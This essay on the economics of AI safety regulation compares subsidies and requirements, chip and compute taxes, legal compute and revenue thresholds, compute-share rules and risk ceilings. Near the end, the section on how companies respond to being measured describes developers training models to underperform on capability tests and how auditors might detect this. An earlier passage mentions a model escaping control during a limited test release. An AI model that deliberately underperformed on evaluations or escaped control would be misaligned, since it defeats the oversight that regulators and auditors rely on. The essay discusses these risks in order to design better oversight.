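Suppose a regulator wants a developer to do 10 million GPU-hours of safety research a month. The regulator believes the last of those hours costs the developer $5 in lost business and is worth $5 to the public, so it could either pay $5 an hour or require 10 million hours. In fact, every hour costs the developer $1 more than the regulator thinks, and the best amount is 8 million hours. The table shows the outcome under two assumptions about how the cost and benefit of an hour change with each extra million hours.

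| | Cost rises 10 cents, benefit falls 40 cents | Cost rises 40 cents, benefit falls 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours done under the subsidy | None | 7.5 million |
| Hours done under the requirement | 10 million | 10 million |
| Loss to society from the subsidy | $16 million | $0.06 million |
| Loss to society from the requirement | $1 million | $1 million |

With the flat cost curve, even the first hour costs the developer $5, so the subsidy buys no hours. With the steep curve, the same mistake barely changes the number of hours. The economist Martin Weitzman found in 1974 that, in general, fixing the quantity is better when costs are relatively flat, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in the quantity (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

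Whether a requirement or a subsidy suits AI safety work better depends on how costs and benefits change as a developer does more of it. A developer that can rent more chips at the going rate pays about the same for each extra chip, which favours a requirement. One that has to take chips from its customers gives up a more valuable use with each chip, which favours a subsidy. If finding a dangerous fault takes a certain amount of testing, doing less would miss it and doing more adds little, so a requirement is safer.

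Weitzman's rule concerns mistakes about cost. If the regulator misjudges the benefit instead, the subsidy and the requirement produce equally large errors, because the developer responds only to its own costs. The benefit of safety research is more uncertain than its cost, so choosing between a subsidy and a requirement addresses only the smaller source of error.

### Does dearer compute make AI safer?

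A tax on AI chips would be simple to collect, and it might seem bound to reduce danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that it could do the opposite. In their model, developers race to build a new system, and each buys compute and splits it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

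Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, A and B set the general level of each, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ × β is greater than α, which means that as spending on compute grows, the added risk from better performance outweighs the gains in safety.

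Suppose α and β are both one half, the odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1 (an 80 percent chance), and a tax makes each developer halve its compute without changing the split. If θ is 2, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent. If θ is one half, they worsen to about 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent, because doing less safety work lowers the odds more than having a weaker system raises them.

Jensen and colleagues think a steep trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, which would favour a tax. But they also cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

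Subsidies can also backfire. A very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can put its cheap compute into safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. When safety became much harder as performance rose, halving one developer's compute price was worse than no subsidy, whichever developer received it.

Even subsidising the more careful developer can lower safety. This often happens when that developer thinks safety is somewhat harder to achieve than its rival does. When they disagree about this, the subsidy reliably helps only if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the careful developer instead fears a disaster more than its rival does, the subsidy can push the rival to cut corners to keep up.

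Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model at many chosen values, so they haven't proved that the patterns always hold. Developers in the model also can't enter or leave the race, and the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance. If it did grow, the heavily subsidised developer might use its advantage to improve performance after all.

### Taxing chips to pay for safety research

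The chip tax that Jones asks about would not depend only on Jensen and colleagues' condition to support safety, because its revenue would pay for safety work even if more expensive compute led developers to do less of their own.

A 2 percent tax on the roughly $50 billion of compute that OpenAI committed to for 2026 would raise $1 billion if the company still bought the same amount. Shulman and Thornley's package would spend that much on AI safety each year. Raising Jones's $100 billion from the same purchases would take a 200 percent tax, and the company would buy less compute at that rate.

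*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists practical advantages of using taxes. Companies already know how to pay taxes, governments already know how to audit them, and the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes in the Senate. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

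They also describe how companies could avoid such taxes by moving their computing to a place with lower rates. If a tax covered only AI, the government would have to decide, for example, whether to count the electricity behind a search engine when the searches later become training data. A tax on chips used for AI would also fall on safety research unless the government exempted it, and the tax office would then have to define safety research.

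A tax on computing operations falls when developers find more efficient methods. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the tokens a model produces, points out that if a company learns to generate 1,000 tokens with half the arithmetic, its tax halves, although the tokens may replace just as much human work. This is a good objection if the aim is to tax lost wages. It is weaker if the aim is safety, because the concern there is what the model can do, and a token tax would miss a dangerous model that its developer uses only for a few experiments.

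Governments can also cap the total number of computing operations and let the market set the price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a scheme in which companies would hold tradable allowances for the operations they use and could sell any they did not need. In the paper's model, companies use fewer operations than they would without the scheme. But a cap on operations does not cap capability, because the efficiency that the scheme rewards would let developers build stronger models under the same cap.

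### Why taxes fail when developers are optimistic

The standard remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million. The regulator estimates a 10 percent chance that the model does $2 billion of harm to others, an expected harm of $200 million. The developer estimates a 1 percent chance, or $20 million. If the developer has to pay for the harm only after it happens, it expects to come out $80 million ahead and releases the model. Liability fails to prevent the release even if the developer could pay for all the harm.

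Charging the developer the regulator's $200 million at release would stop the release. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that an upfront tax is harder to set when the developer can first test the model on a limited number of users. If the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger, they also disagree about the value of the test and about how much the developer would lose in an accident. The right tax has to correct for both disagreements, so the regulator must know what the developer believes. If the regulator asks, the developer can lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

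Their alternative needs only the regulator's own beliefs. The regulator either allows the release or requires a limited test and uses the results to approve or withdraw the model. They compare this to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which the company chose for itself. The main weakness is that testing has to be reversible. If a model could escape control or help build a weapon during the test, withdrawing it afterwards would be too late.

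Guerreiro and colleagues discuss work by Gans, who found that upfront taxes can reach the best outcome in a model of several research paths with uncertain harms. They attribute the difference from their own result to the private beliefs in their model. For a regulator that doesn't know what a company will learn about a technology's dangers, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a compromise: a fixed tax with a hard limit on quantity, or a limit that moves as the regulator learns. The hard limit guards against the worst case under a simple tax on research, in which a company learns nothing for a while and then stays just hopeful enough to continue.

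### What legal thresholds measure

Thresholds in AI law mostly determine who has to follow a rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that passed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train.

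| Measure | What it stands in for | If compute gets cheaper | If methods improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | How capable and dangerous a model is | More developers cross the line, including some far behind the leaders | Equally capable models fall below the line |
| Training cost | Capability, and the developer's means | Equally large models fall below the line | Equally capable models fall below the line |
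| Revenue | Ability to afford compliance | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $220 million on chips that rent for $2 an hour and run at a quarter of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the price per operation fell by three-quarters, the same run would cost about $56 million, which is below SB 1047's $100 million threshold. A developer could then use up to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied.

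SB 1047 would have measured cost at the average market price of cloud computing, as the developer reasonably assessed it. Suppose an efficient run passed the operations test with 40 million hours on H100 chips. In March 2026 the run would have cost $94 million at SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price and $112 million on the firm's composite index, so the developer's choice of index could have decided whether the bill applied.

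Revenue is much easier to check, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the rules by putting its models in a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product could train a very capable model and remain exempt from the strictest duties. The delay of up to a year also matters when companies grow quickly. A company whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

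Thresholds can also change for political reasons. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, SB 53's sponsors responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only lawmakers can make them. The European Commission can amend its own threshold, so it should be able to respond to better methods more quickly.

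Developers that cross these thresholds must test, report and publish, but they don't have to do any set amount of safety research. The September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies doesn't require a set amount either. It calls for internal safety teams and outside auditors but doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety, so a company could comply with a small team that had hardly any chips.

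### Minimum shares and risk ceilings

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that would regulate AI research directly. One version would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Anthropic spent about 27 percent of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026. If the July week it reported was typical, about 4 percent went to safety.

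Another proposal would cap risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1 percent is enormous, but thinks even that limit might be extremely hard to meet while AI is speeding up its own development.

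Gan compares the two in the single-laboratory model from the previous section. Fixed shares determine when each new capability arrives, but the risk then depends on how well safety research works. A ceiling limits the risk, but the timing then depends on that research. Gan sets both so that each delays development by a year if safety research is as productive as assumed. If it is half as productive, the ceiling delays development by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52 months. The shares still cause a year's delay, but if safety research achieves nothing, they raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model.

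A regulator may want to commit to both a ceiling on danger and a deadline, since a rival could overtake a laboratory that waits too long. Gan calculates when a laboratory can meet both. Without safety knowledge, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if every chip is used for safety research, so the research takes at least about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

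One plan that works at 69 percent of the assumed productivity puts all compute into safety for a year and then repeats the original development schedule. The laboratory's compute quadruples during that year, so the same research needs an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety work. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. At the full assumed productivity, a cheaper plan gives customers some service after 7.5 months and also leaves about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

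A monthly ceiling on the risk of catastrophe gives weak protection by itself. Gan's ceiling is about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent in total. An industry that stayed exactly at that level for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on total risk over those 30 months would control this directly, but it would depend on the same uncertain estimates.

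### How companies respond to being measured

Requiring a company to do a set share of safety research gives it a reason to relabel other work as safety. China has created a similar incentive by taxing firms at a lower rate if they spend more than a set share of their sales on research. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of the research spending these firms reported. Relabelling work as safety research would probably be easier, because much safety research also improves capability.

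AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the code and results of work that counts towards the minimum. Suppose a method costs $10 million to find and would be worth $30 million to a developer that kept it secret. If rivals can read about it the next day, most of that advantage disappears, so the developer has little reason to pass it off as safety work. An auditor then mainly has to check that the work was published. But developers won't want to use their best models and code in research they have to publish, and safety researchers most need to study those. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, allowing some redactions, and raising the share if the results are useful.

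Developers could also get around a minimum for customer use of compute by selling it to a friendly company that generates training examples and sends them back. AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do. Percentage rules also don't limit total compute. A laboratory that had to cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 5 percent could do as much of that research as before once it had ten times the compute. If its compute doubled every six months, it would reach that level in about 20 months.

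Companies also design products to fall just under a regulatory limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections. The government tightened the rules a year later to cover them. A model developer could do something similar by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under SB 53's threshold, but the law's paperwork is so cheap next to a $220 million training run that few would bother. The incentive would be much stronger if crossing the threshold meant a pause or a large tax.

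When a rule depends on a test, the product may behave differently during the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. AI Futures Project thinks a developer facing limits on capability might train its models to underperform. It also thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by reviewing the developer's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

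A risk ceiling is harder to satisfy with relabelled work than a compute share, because assessors can look at everything the company does. It also rewards a developer for choosing a safer but less efficient design, which a compute share does not. But companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use a judgement about risk to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder, but corruption is easier to spot because an auditor can count compute.

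### Whose estimate should count?

Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and would halve the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. If that chance is 1 percent a year, the rule prevents an average of $0.5 billion of damage a year, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 10 percent, the rule prevents an average of $5 billion a year and is worth the cost. The developer, the public and outside experts may each give a different probability, and a government has to choose one before it can set a tax or a cap.

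The developer knows its own models best, but it doesn't bear most of the loss, and people who build something may sincerely underrate its dangers. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are the optimists and judge every outcome by the beliefs of society as a whole. That is reasonable when the harm falls on strangers, but someone still has to determine what society believes. The public bears the risk and has the best claim to decide how much of it to accept, but most people can't judge whether the risk is 1 or 10 percent. Experts can judge this better, but they disagree enormously, and those who fear AI may be more likely to study its dangers.

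Independent assessors with access to the models are best placed to estimate the probability of harm, the public should decide what avoiding a given risk is worth, and the developer's audited accounts can show what compliance costs. The probability is the hardest of these to determine. AI Futures Project suggests a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company. If three assessors put a developer's monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, their simple average is 3.7 percent and the middle estimate is 1 percent. Under a 1 percent ceiling, the developer would have to stop if the regulator used the average but could continue if it used the middle estimate.

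Audits and published accounts can reduce the part of the disagreement that comes from unequal information. Under SB 53, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part. They also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. IFP, an American think tank, wants companies to publish more about how far AI is automating their research. It also wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year, which is less than half the cost of the $220 million training run above.

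Published records would also let outsiders check who estimates well. Developers and auditors could both predict how many serious incidents a model will cause in its first year. If the developer predicts 2, the auditor predicts 10 and the model causes 9, a regulator has a good reason to trust the auditor more about the next model. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, however, and the auditor's record on incidents would be weaker evidence of how well it estimates the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.
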